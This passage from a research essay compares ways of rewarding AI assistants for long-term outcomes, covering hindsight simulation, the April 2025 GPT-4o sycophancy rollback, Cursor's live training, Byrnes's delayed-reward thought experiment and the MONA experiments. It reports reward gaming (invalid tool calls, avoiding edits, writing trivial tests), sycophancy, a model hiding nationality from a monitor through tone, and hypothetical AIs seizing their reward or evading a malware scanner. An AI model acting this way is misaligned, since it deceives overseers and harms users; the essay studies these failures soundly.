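By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, a company that tested these two assistants on immediate ratings would need about 12,700 people to detect the difference of 0.05 points, and it would then choose the worse assistant. The difference in the second rating is large enough to detect with about 50 people.

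The evidence is somewhat weaker than 200 participants would suggest. There were only ten scenarios, and people in the same scenario could get the same replies, so their results weren't fully independent. However, Liang and colleagues report that the assistant trained with hindsight did consistently better across the scenarios. The purchases were also imaginary, and participants learned the outcome a moment later from an on-screen message. The study shows that people respond to this kind of hindsight much as the simulated customers did, but it can't show whether they would be happier with the advice after a year.

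A separate check compared the 70-billion-parameter rater with people. For each of ten scenarios, 30 people chose between two stores, and the model agreed with the majority every time. With so few scenarios, a model that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of matching all ten.

The researchers also gave the shopping assistants general tests of truthfulness and privacy, without any further training:

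| Test | Original Llama-3-8B | After RLHF | After RLHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting invented answers (HaluEval) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Spotting invented content in summaries (HaluEval) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Average accuracy on hallucination tasks (TrustLLM) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Changing answers to suit the user, lower is better (TrustLLM) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusing to reveal private information (TrustLLM) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

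HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so the RLHF version did about as well as guessing. RLHS improved on the original model in every row, though some of the gains are small and Liang and colleagues give no margins of error. The effect on how a model handles private email addresses is still notable, because the training data was 10,000 comparisons about shopping.

### What happens when the simulator is wrong

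RLHS removes the reward for persuading the rater, but an assistant can still earn reward from the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the simulator in the television example wrongly gives option B a 99 percent chance of having 8K. Buying B would then have a hindsight value of 0.98, compared with 0.71 for C. The assistant can't have caused this mistake, but in training it will try both recommendations and learn to repeat the one that scores better. The programs that beat KataGo found errors in its value function in much the same way.

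Even an accurate simulator can leave out relevant information. In one scenario, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Option A cost $950 and option B cost $770, and both had adjustable racks. An assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only A had them, so the customer bought A and overpaid by $180. Under partial hindsight, the rater learned only whether the purchased item was suitable, so it could not discover that a cheaper one existed. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of the method. They also tested "oracle hindsight", which gives the rater the full information.

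In the shopping experiments, modest simulation errors did little harm. Llama-2-7B was less accurate than the larger model when it simulated the results itself, but utility after PPO training was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 using the larger model. However, the customer could only buy one of three items or nothing, so there were few simulation errors for the assistant to find.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines the problem for simulators in general. It calls a simulator exploitable if the simulator ranks a worse policy above a better one. The paper proves that if a policy's action probabilities can vary freely, even within a small range, any simulator that affects the choice of policy is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly. This holds even if the choice is restricted to policies close to the best.

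Small reversals may be harmless, so the paper also works out how far ahead a simulator can safely look. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next step, and ε the largest reversal the developer will tolerate, on a scale where each step earns between 0 and 1. The safe horizon is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With an error of 1 percentage point and a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.1 points extends it only to about 33. If the developer keeps the error at 1 point and simulates 100 steps, the simulator could score one policy almost 50 points above another that is really almost 50 points better. The most any policy can earn is 100. These are worst cases for simple worlds with a finite number of situations, and training may never encounter such a reversal. But a television purchase turns out well or badly in one step,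 so the success of RLHS there is weak evidence about a simulated year of trading.

Some developers reduce these errors by computing results instead of predicting them. *LOGIGEN* (2026) generates over 20,000 tasks for assistants in roles such as bank teller or hotel concierge. A working database enforces the business's rules, and the reward depends on whether the assistant leaves the database in the correct final state. A language model still plays the customer, but the assistant can't earn the reward just by claiming to have made the booking. This approach works when people can write down all the rules that matter. The small-business adviser's clients depend on competitors, staff and interest rates, which nobody can describe with such exact rules.

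### From a product table to a year of business

The simulated shopper could learn that a television lacked 8K because the researchers had put every item's features in a table before the conversation began. A simulation of next year's profits has no such table to draw on. If the same model rates the advice and simulates its consequences, the simulation contains only what the model could already have predicted, although spelling out the consequences may still help it use that knowledge.

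*Augur* (2026) tested whether such simulations help. Four language models judged 50 product and policy decisions, once from the decision's title alone and once with a simulation of how people would react over time. The simulation missed the target the researchers had set in advance, which required an average improvement of at least 6 percentage points and most of the models gaining more correct answers than they lost. It helped most with the decisions the models found hardest to judge from the title, which suggests that it might still be useful for unusual advice.

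Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough for processes with many stages, and say that such cases will need simulations that adapt to the context. They also note that people with different preferences and attitudes to risk may value the same outcome differently. They expect the method to improve as models get better at prediction.

In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to simulate consequences over months and years. Their system gives a language model a question and an answer, and the model lists events that might follow, then events that might follow those. It estimates how likely and serious each event is and how it would affect particular groups of people. The assistant then revises its answer, and the researchers train it to prefer the revised version. GPT-4o, another language model, usually judged the results better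 than those of other methods.

This is evidence that a language model judges the answers to be safer. Sun and colleagues didn't compare the predicted events with a set of real outcomes. They did describe Volkswagen's emissions cheating to the system without names or dates, and it predicted investigations and public anger, but the scandal was very likely in the model's training data. Of the errors the researchers found in the simulated chains of events, 72 percent were causal inconsistencies.

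Their simulator also takes the assistant's answer as input, but RLHS depends on keeping the two separate. An answer that confidently describes its own benefits might lead the simulator to predict better events. Separating them is easy in the shop, where the simulator needs only the fact that the customer bought option B. With a business plan, the client's action may be to follow 20 pages of advice, and a simulator can't predict the result without those pages. Another model could reduce the plan to a neutral list of actions, such as borrowing £40,000 and hiring two people, but it might repeat the plan's false claims as facts.

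A simulator fitted to past clients would also be least reliable for new kinds of advice. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied simulators that generate video of what follows an action, and found that their errors come largely from missing data. They could adapt their simulator to a new environment with as few as 50 real episodes by collecting data where it was likely to be wrong. The adviser's company could easily check its simulator against 50 real clients a year, but profits are much noisier than the movements of objects in a video. With 25 clients following a new plan and 25 following the old one, the company could reliably detect a difference in annual profit only if it were about £40,000 or more, so a simulator error of £20,000 per client could go unnoticed.

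## Assistants updated on user reactions within hours or days

Companies with popular AI assistants can learn how people respond to an answer without a simulator, because millions of real users respond every day. A company can train on these reactions within hours. But most of them are approval rewards, since someone who clicks thumbs-up on business advice hasn't tried it yet.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

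In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had seemed beneficial when tested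 separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
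| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If engineers separately tested two changes that each add 10 percentage points to the weight of user feedback, both would pass, even though the changes together would train the model to flatter users.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. In A/B tests, a small number of users also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company trusted the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

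OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode.

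In that first account, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. On 2 May, it published a longer list of changes. OpenAI said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B tests looked good. It would also rely more on hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and add tests for sycophancy. These checks all take place before a launch, and none measures long-term satisfaction.

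A better early measure may help more than a longer test, as in Microsoft's Bing experiment. People who enjoy flattery in the first week could well enjoy it in the sixth month, so a longer test of the same reactions might have favoured the same version. OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

### What reporters found about engagement

OpenAI's two accounts deal mainly with training and testing. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, also covers the company's commercial goals. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

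The reporters found that by April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure. Engineers narrowed many candidates for the April update down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One candidate, known internally as HH, did best in the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users excessively, but OpenAI released it anyway.

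This fits with OpenAI's statement that it looks at "usage patterns" as well as ratings in its A/B tests, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model to increase return visits. By these accounts, OpenAI used the thumbs data in training and return visits to help choose between finished versions. Choosing from a handful of candidates is a far weaker form of optimization than training, but in this case both favoured flattery.

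Hill and Valentino-DeVries also cast doubt on how much the rollback achieved. OpenAI described the restored version, a late-March update known as GG, as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The company kept GG to avoid losing its gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5, a less flattering default model, until August.

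The reporters identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. A list of cases can't show how many of these crises would have happened without the chatbot, or which version made them more likely. OpenAI couldn't have worked this out at the time either, because it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

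OpenAI had some evidence that a rise in daily visits doesn't necessarily mean users are better off. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", and a spokesperson said that return visits show that ChatGPT is useful. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year, less than three months away. Six months earlier, OpenAI had promised to focus on long-term satisfaction.

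### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on user reactions much faster, in a cycle of about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor deploys a version of the model and collects billions of tokens from its work with users. It converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests the result for unexpected faults. If the tests go well, it releases the new version.

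At that pace, Cursor could complete about 1,750 rounds, one after another, before one 12-month outcome arrived. The speed also avoids stale data, because the model being trained is the one that produced the records, or almost the same. Jackson and colleagues chose real users over simulated ones because people are much harder to simulate than computers. They describe the reward from real users as noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data.

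*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next change, handles over 400 million requests a day. It gets as many requests in just over two seconds as the small-business adviser gets clients in a year. Tab doesn't make a suggestion every time, but when it does, Cursor can record whether the user accepts it.

Jackson and colleagues reported two ways in which Composer learned to game its reward. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. If the model succeeds 20 percent of the time on some kind of task, an attempt with valid calls earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded one earns 0. Cursor fixed this by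 counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking users to clarify their requests, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were probably useful. But nothing in the reward would eventually favour editing again, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

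Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with in live training than in simulated training, because real users complain when they don't get what they need. This is convincing for broken calls and missing edits, which users notice immediately, but less so for a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year.

Cursor also measures whether the model's edits persist in the user's code. This is closer to an outcome than an immediate reaction is, because the user has had a chance to run the code and remove it, although code can also persist because nobody has checked it. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits persisted 2.28 percent more often after live training, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't state how long an edit must last to count.

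Cursor's users currently respond to most edits within an hour. The company expects them to return less often, perhaps every few hours, as its models take on longer tasks, and it is adapting its training to match. It would then get fewer rewards, but each would reflect a user's view of a finished piece of work.

### Why a company that waits can lose customers

Suppose two companies sell business advice through AI assistants. One updates its assistant every week on user reactions, and the other waits a year to update on clients' profits. An update based on profits adds 10 points of benefit to clients, while a weekly update adds only half a point because reactions are a poor guide to what helps them. After a year, the first company has gained 26 points from its 52 updates, and the second is about to gain its first 10.

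Frequent updates do harm if user reactions reward something harmful. If each weekly update instead leaves clients half a point worse off, the fast company's assistant will be 26 points worse after a year. Its ratings will have risen throughout, so the company may also have taken customers from the one that waited.

The slower company's results may also arrive too late for the model that produced them:

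| Interval | Length | Number that fit into 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's training cycle | About 5 hours | About 1,750 |
| From GPT-4o's late March update to its April update, 2025 | About 4 weeks | 13 |
| Average time between GPT-4o's major updates, 2024–25 | About 10 weeks | 5 |
| From GPT-4o's launch to its replacement as ChatGPT's default | 15 months | Fewer than 1 |

Someone who followed GPT-4o's advice at its launch in May 2024 could have reported a 12-month result before GPT-5 replaced it. But OpenAI had released five major updates by then, so the advice would have come from a noticeably different model than the one in use. Cursor also replaces its models quickly. Its March 2026 results were for Composer 1.5, and it has since announced a successor to Composer 2 in *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

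The company also bears most of the cost of waiting, while its clients get most of the benefit. Say the small-business adviser has 10,000 clients who each pay £600 a year, and training on annual profits would eventually add £1,000 a year to each client's profit. Together the clients would gain £10 million a year. If that led another 1 percent of them to renew, the company would gain £60,000. But if 5 percent of them left for a more pleasing rival during the wait, it would lose £300,000.

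The company would find it hard to charge more for better advice, because clients' profits vary so much for other reasons that no client could tell that the advice had added £1,000. The company would need as many clients as it gets in eight years to demonstrate the gain. Clients can easily see which assistant is friendlier and faster, so companies have more reason to compete on those qualities.

A company can still release models while it waits for outcomes. It can keep updating on user reactions, record what happens to a sample of users, and then use those results to correct its rewards. This costs much less than pausing releases for a year, but the company still has to pay for the records and be willing to reverse changes that users liked.

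### When fast feedback and profit protect users

The GPT-4o episode is also an argument for fast feedback. OpenAI identified the problem two days after completing the rollout, largely because users complained loudly. A company that looked only at annual outcomes would have kept the flattering version in use for a year. Users complained less about the milder sycophancy of the March update, and OpenAI was slower to deal with it.

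Like other online platforms, a company that sells subscriptions also has a financial reason to care whether users are satisfied beyond the first week. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that developers adjusting a chatbot may face the same measurement problem as those adjusting a social media feed.

On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If each further month adds half of what remains, a one-week test captures about 15 percent of the total effect and a three-month test about 88 percent. Short tests also miss many subscription decisions. If customers renew every 30 days, fewer than half of them reach a renewal date during a two-week test. Even a chatbot company that cares only about revenue therefore has good reason to follow some users for several months.

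This protects users as long as they can judge the product themselves. A programmer whose code keeps breaking will probably cancel, while someone who gets pleasant but poor career advice may renew for years.

Developers have said little about measuring how users fare over months or years. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after releasing GPT-5. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 percent. Repeated samples could show whether these shares are rising, but OpenAI would have to follow people who use different versions to find out whether the chatbot contributes to the problem. Cursor checks whether edits persist after delivery, but its plans for slower feedback extend to hours rather than months.

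Competition might also encourage better practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges that commercial competition can lead to a race to the bottom. But he argues that companies also compete for staff, and that employers become more interested in a safety practice when recruits who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. The same could happen with long-term studies of users, but only if companies publish enough about them for recruits to compare.

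### Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days

The same essay, from November 2026, proposes a legal waiting period for the most advanced models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A company that develops a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the abilities of future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially.

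Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from improving their successors so quickly that people lose control. The wait is meant to leave time for safety checks, not to collect evidence about how users fare. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, links the difference between Anthropic's 14-day wait and Amodei's recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait. A law requiring all companies to wait would reduce the competitive pressure, because each would lose less by waiting.

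Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A full pause of 12 months would be almost nine times as long as six weeks, and would use up the lead that Amodei thinks US companies have over China, which Parekh reports as rarely more than six to twelve months.

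A wait that applies only to the newest model slows progress less, because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

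Ninety days is long enough to find out whether a subscriber renews or software keeps working, but a small business that took an assistant's advice on the first day would still have to wait nine months to learn its annual profit.

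## The proposal to hold back a reward for a year, and its critics

The wait would matter less if one late reward were enough to train the AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has described a case in which an AI gets its only reward a year after finishing a job that may take several years.

### A billion dollars and a year of checks

In Byrnes's thought experiment, an AI gets a bank account with $100,000 in it and instructions to make money. Its owner promises to press a reward button a year after withdrawing $1 billion from the account. During that year, lawyers and accountants look for law-breaking or other misconduct. The owner alone decides what counts as misconduct, so the AI should ask in advance about anything doubtful.

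The owner doesn't have to understand the AI's business plan. Byrnes argues that people can judge most work by waiting to see whether it fails. A company that hires a bad head of marketing, for example, eventually notices that it has no new customers. He makes an exception for work such as designing a bridge, where failure comes much later and is catastrophic.

A year is long enough to expose some kinds of misconduct but not others. Customers who never receive their goods complain within weeks, but Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests for about six years before regulators exposed it in 2015. Someone who held back the company's reward for a year would probably still have given it.

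Byrnes also assumes that the AI cares only about the reward button and can't yet manipulate its owner or steal the button. He admits this is rather implausible for an AI that can make a billion dollars by itself, but says the same point holds for a smaller project, such as a successful app.

### Training on a late reward and planning for one

Byrnes was partly responding to Carlsmith's April 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Carlsmith wrote that profit may eventually show whether a business strategy worked, but that training on such a late signal can take a lot of serial time and provides few data points. Byrnes replied that the same argument would prove that no human could set out to make a billion dollars and succeed. People also went to the moon without practising on thousands of landings.

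Carlsmith's objection and Byrnes's reply are both correct, because Carlsmith was writing about training on a late reward and Byrnes about planning for one. Suppose the billion-dollar project takes five years. With the year of checks, a developer gets one result every six years, so a thousand successive rounds of training would take 6,000 years. An AI that can already plan doesn't need those rounds. It uses the knowledge and skills it has, and the promised reward gives it a reason to use them.

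People who pursue distant goals also get a lot of feedback along the way. NASA flew 20 crewed missions in its Mercury, Gemini and Apollo programmes before Apollo 11 landed on the moon, and it could correct mistakes after each one. Byrnes's AI could likewise check its bank balance every day and drop a product that wasn't selling, so it would get most of the information it needed before its reward arrived.

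The harder requirement is that the AI must want the reward enough to work six years for it. Byrnes compares his method to giving someone a few doses of an addictive drug and then offering more only in return for work. For an AI, the first doses would have to be quick rewards, and its desire for them might not extend to a reward six years away. If the AI discounted rewards by 1 percent a day, a reward after six years would be worth less than a billionth of an immediate one, and almost any quick reward would distract it.

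If the AI does want the reward that much, the worse problem is that it could take the reward without earning it. Byrnes expects the method to produce enormous profits for a while and then end in catastrophe, because a sufficiently capable AI could brainwash the owner, kidnap the owner's children or seize the reward button. He suggests that keeping the reward in an underground bunker would only delay this. The year of checks wouldn't help either, since the owner can't withhold a reward that the AI controls.

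Byrnes also thinks the method would fail at alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Such research has no measure of success like a bank balance, so the AI would earn its reward by convincing the owner, and experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that AI systems doing this research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to sabotage the work. Carlsmith is more hopeful about the parts of alignment research that people can test by experiment, and most worried about the parts they can judge only by thinking and arguing.

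### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose that AI systems should learn from long-term results as well as plan for them. They object to approval rewards mainly because these limit what a system can discover. If experts judge advice before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call "human prejudgement", the system can't learn strategies that the experts underrate.

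They would use "grounded" rewards instead, which come from the system's environment. A health assistant's reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's might depend on exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is better evidence about the recipe than an expert's opinion of it.

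Silver and Sutton also want each system to have a continuous "stream" of experience instead of a series of short conversations. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and diet for months and adjust its advice to the long-term trend. It could recommend steps that bring no benefit at first, or even do some harm, if they contribute to a better result later.

However, one of Silver and Sutton's leading examples, the mathematics program AlphaProof, depends on very fast feedback. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. A tutoring service with a million students and one exam result per student each year would need a century to collect 100 million results. Silver and Sutton suggest that systems could estimate values from unfinished streams of experience and use a model of the world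 to predict the effects of their advice. Those methods save time, but they bring back the errors of value functions and simulators.

Silver and Sutton count the wait itself as a possible safety benefit. A new drug needs real-world trials even if an AI designed it, and they think such delays may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

A grounded reward can arrive quickly, and it can still be a bad reward. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit, health measures and exam results, but also visits and likes. A user's return to ChatGPT the next day is a real event in the world, but OpenAI's choice of a flattering model in April 2025 shows how misleading that signal can be.

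To deal with badly chosen signals, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that selects and combines signals to fit the user's goal. The user's satisfaction would help correct the network's choices. The system would again ultimately depend on the user's approval, although the user would give it after experiencing some of the consequences. That should work for a fitness plan that leaves someone exhausted within a week, but much less well for a diet that feels good for ten years while damaging the person's heart. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their method can't guarantee good goals, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act independently for long periods.

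Byrnes is more pessimistic about such rewards. He has asked people to write a reward function that would make an AI support human well-being, and offered to explain how an AI could game whatever they wrote. He considers the billion-dollar project easier because its owner can see the money and has a year to investigate.

Silver is now pursuing the idea at Ineffable Intelligence, a new laboratory in London. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Huang and Lin for one of the laboratory's investors, describes a planned system that learns everything from its own experience, without pre-training. The system would start without the knowledge of medicine and business that language models get from text, so it would probably need even more outcomes to learn from.

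### Judging a plan before anyone carries it out

The research organisation Ought made nearly the opposite proposal. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues that developers should supervise a system's process, meaning the steps by which it reaches a decision, instead of its outcomes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its plan for unfolding in space, and they couldn't have launched a thousand telescopes to find out. Ought describes three ways to build a business adviser:

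| Approach | How the adviser learns |
|---|---|
| Outcome-based | It learns which decisions on trades, product launches and hiring led to good returns or other long-term results |
| Process-based | It imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to examine them |
| In between | It imitates such decisions, but uses a prediction of long-term results to choose between those that look equally good |

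The process-based adviser only has to wait for the supervisor's opinion. A company could collect judgements on 10,000 business plans in weeks, but it would have to wait a year to see its clients' profits.

Ought's other reason is that capable systems will eventually game any measure of outcomes. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, has raised a similar worry about rewarding AI systems for results such as profit. For example, an AI adviser could raise a client's profit by deceiving the client's lenders, and a reward based on the client's accounts would encourage it to deceive them again.

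But Ought also expected strong pressure to train whole systems on final results, because doing so can almost always improve a single measure that developers care about. Each part then changes to suit that measure, and people can no longer tell what it does on its own. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones.

The best early evidence for process supervision came from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model trained on judgements of individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers. OpenAI didn't know how well this result would hold outside mathematics. A marker can usually check a line of algebra as soon as it is written, but nobody can judge a decision to hire two people with the same confidence when it is made.

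### The MONA experiments

Rewarding each step doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards, so an early step also gets credit for making later rewards easier to earn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) that removes this credit. Byrnes's post *Thoughts on process-based supervision* treats MONA as a new name for the idea that Ought had promoted.

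Instead of the return, MONA considers only the reward for the current step:

MONA reward = Iₜ + Aₜ

Here Iₜ is the immediate reward and Aₜ is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The system can still learn to take steps towards a distant goal, but only steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

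Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where cheating took at least two steps. In the first, a language model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, and the program earned a reward for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which a bad program could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did poorly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, which used the same rewards for each step, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, because writing easier tests no longer increased the reward for the test-writing step.

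In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to approve it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the applications so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the monitor detected almost none of this. For one applicant, with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the model described her finances favourably when the application said she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without it.

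The third setting was a simple grid in which a program had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so a program that blocked the camera could push in a second box and collect another reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the results from the data that the MONA researchers had released, then tried replacing their perfect overseer with one that learned from examples:

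| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows are good evidence that MONA can remove this kind of cheating in a small, artificial world. The last row is much weaker evidence. Heath's program usually failed to push a box into the hole at all, and a program that can't do that won't cheat either. It also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might have improved its performance or brought the cheating back.

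Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on outcomes. In the loan setting, they passed each summary to a second model that training didn't change, and based the reward on that model's decision. The cheating returned because the model being trained learned to influence the second model through the tone of its summaries. The researchers concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turned out.

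That advice conflicts with the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues, in which raters see a simulated result before they give a rating. The two methods protect against different failures. Hindsight makes it harder for an assistant to win a high rating with a false claim about a television. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA can't stop this kind of cheating, because the cheating takes only one step. If an adviser gives a misleading 20-page business plan in a single answer, MONA treats the whole plan as one step and rewards it according to what the overseer believes.

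MONA looks more useful for an AI that carries out a plan over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI that learns to make a profit by sending ransomware, while a scanner checks its outgoing files for malicious code. If developers penalise the AI whenever the scanner finds some, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing a file brings no reward unless the overseer sees a good reason for it. The owner in Byrnes's scenario would have to find the ransomware during the year of checks.

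### The judge's foresight as the limit

The drawback is that a system can't learn a good strategy if the judge doesn't recognise its value. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that this move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Silver and Sutton want to remove this same limit.

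Judges can also approve of something harmful. In the 1980s, a system trained on doctors' approval would have learned to prescribe the heart drugs that raised deaths in the CAST trial.

However, the judge doesn't need to predict outcomes perfectly. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that rewards for individual steps preserve the best outcome only if the highest-rewarded actions are also the best as measured by the final result. A judge who overestimates the profit from every plan by 50% still picks the right plan. But if the judge ranks a bank loan above a better alternative, or scores the two equally, the adviser may learn to recommend the loan.

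A system trained with MONA can also do better than its overseer. Suppose the overseer scores each action by how well an expert would do if they took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if these scores are accurate, the trained system does at least as well as the expert in every situation. It can do better because it can choose the best of many possible actions at each step, including some the expert may have overlooked. But the proof assumes accurate scores, and for year-long business decisions these are as hard to get as the outcomes themselves.

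Developers could try to get better scores by consulting more people. Farquhar and colleagues suggest prediction markets or entire research projects, which can be slow because training doesn't need the answers immediately. But a more capable judge may detect the system's plan without telling anyone. In the loan example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

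For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They think developers can still detect and correct most cheating, but that MONA will be worth its drawbacks if AI systems start using strategies that people can't evaluate.

### From short tasks to long ones

Both proposals become easier if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. The billion-dollar AI must already have learned to plan, and a process-based adviser must handle a year of business after training on decisions that a supervisor can judge in an hour.

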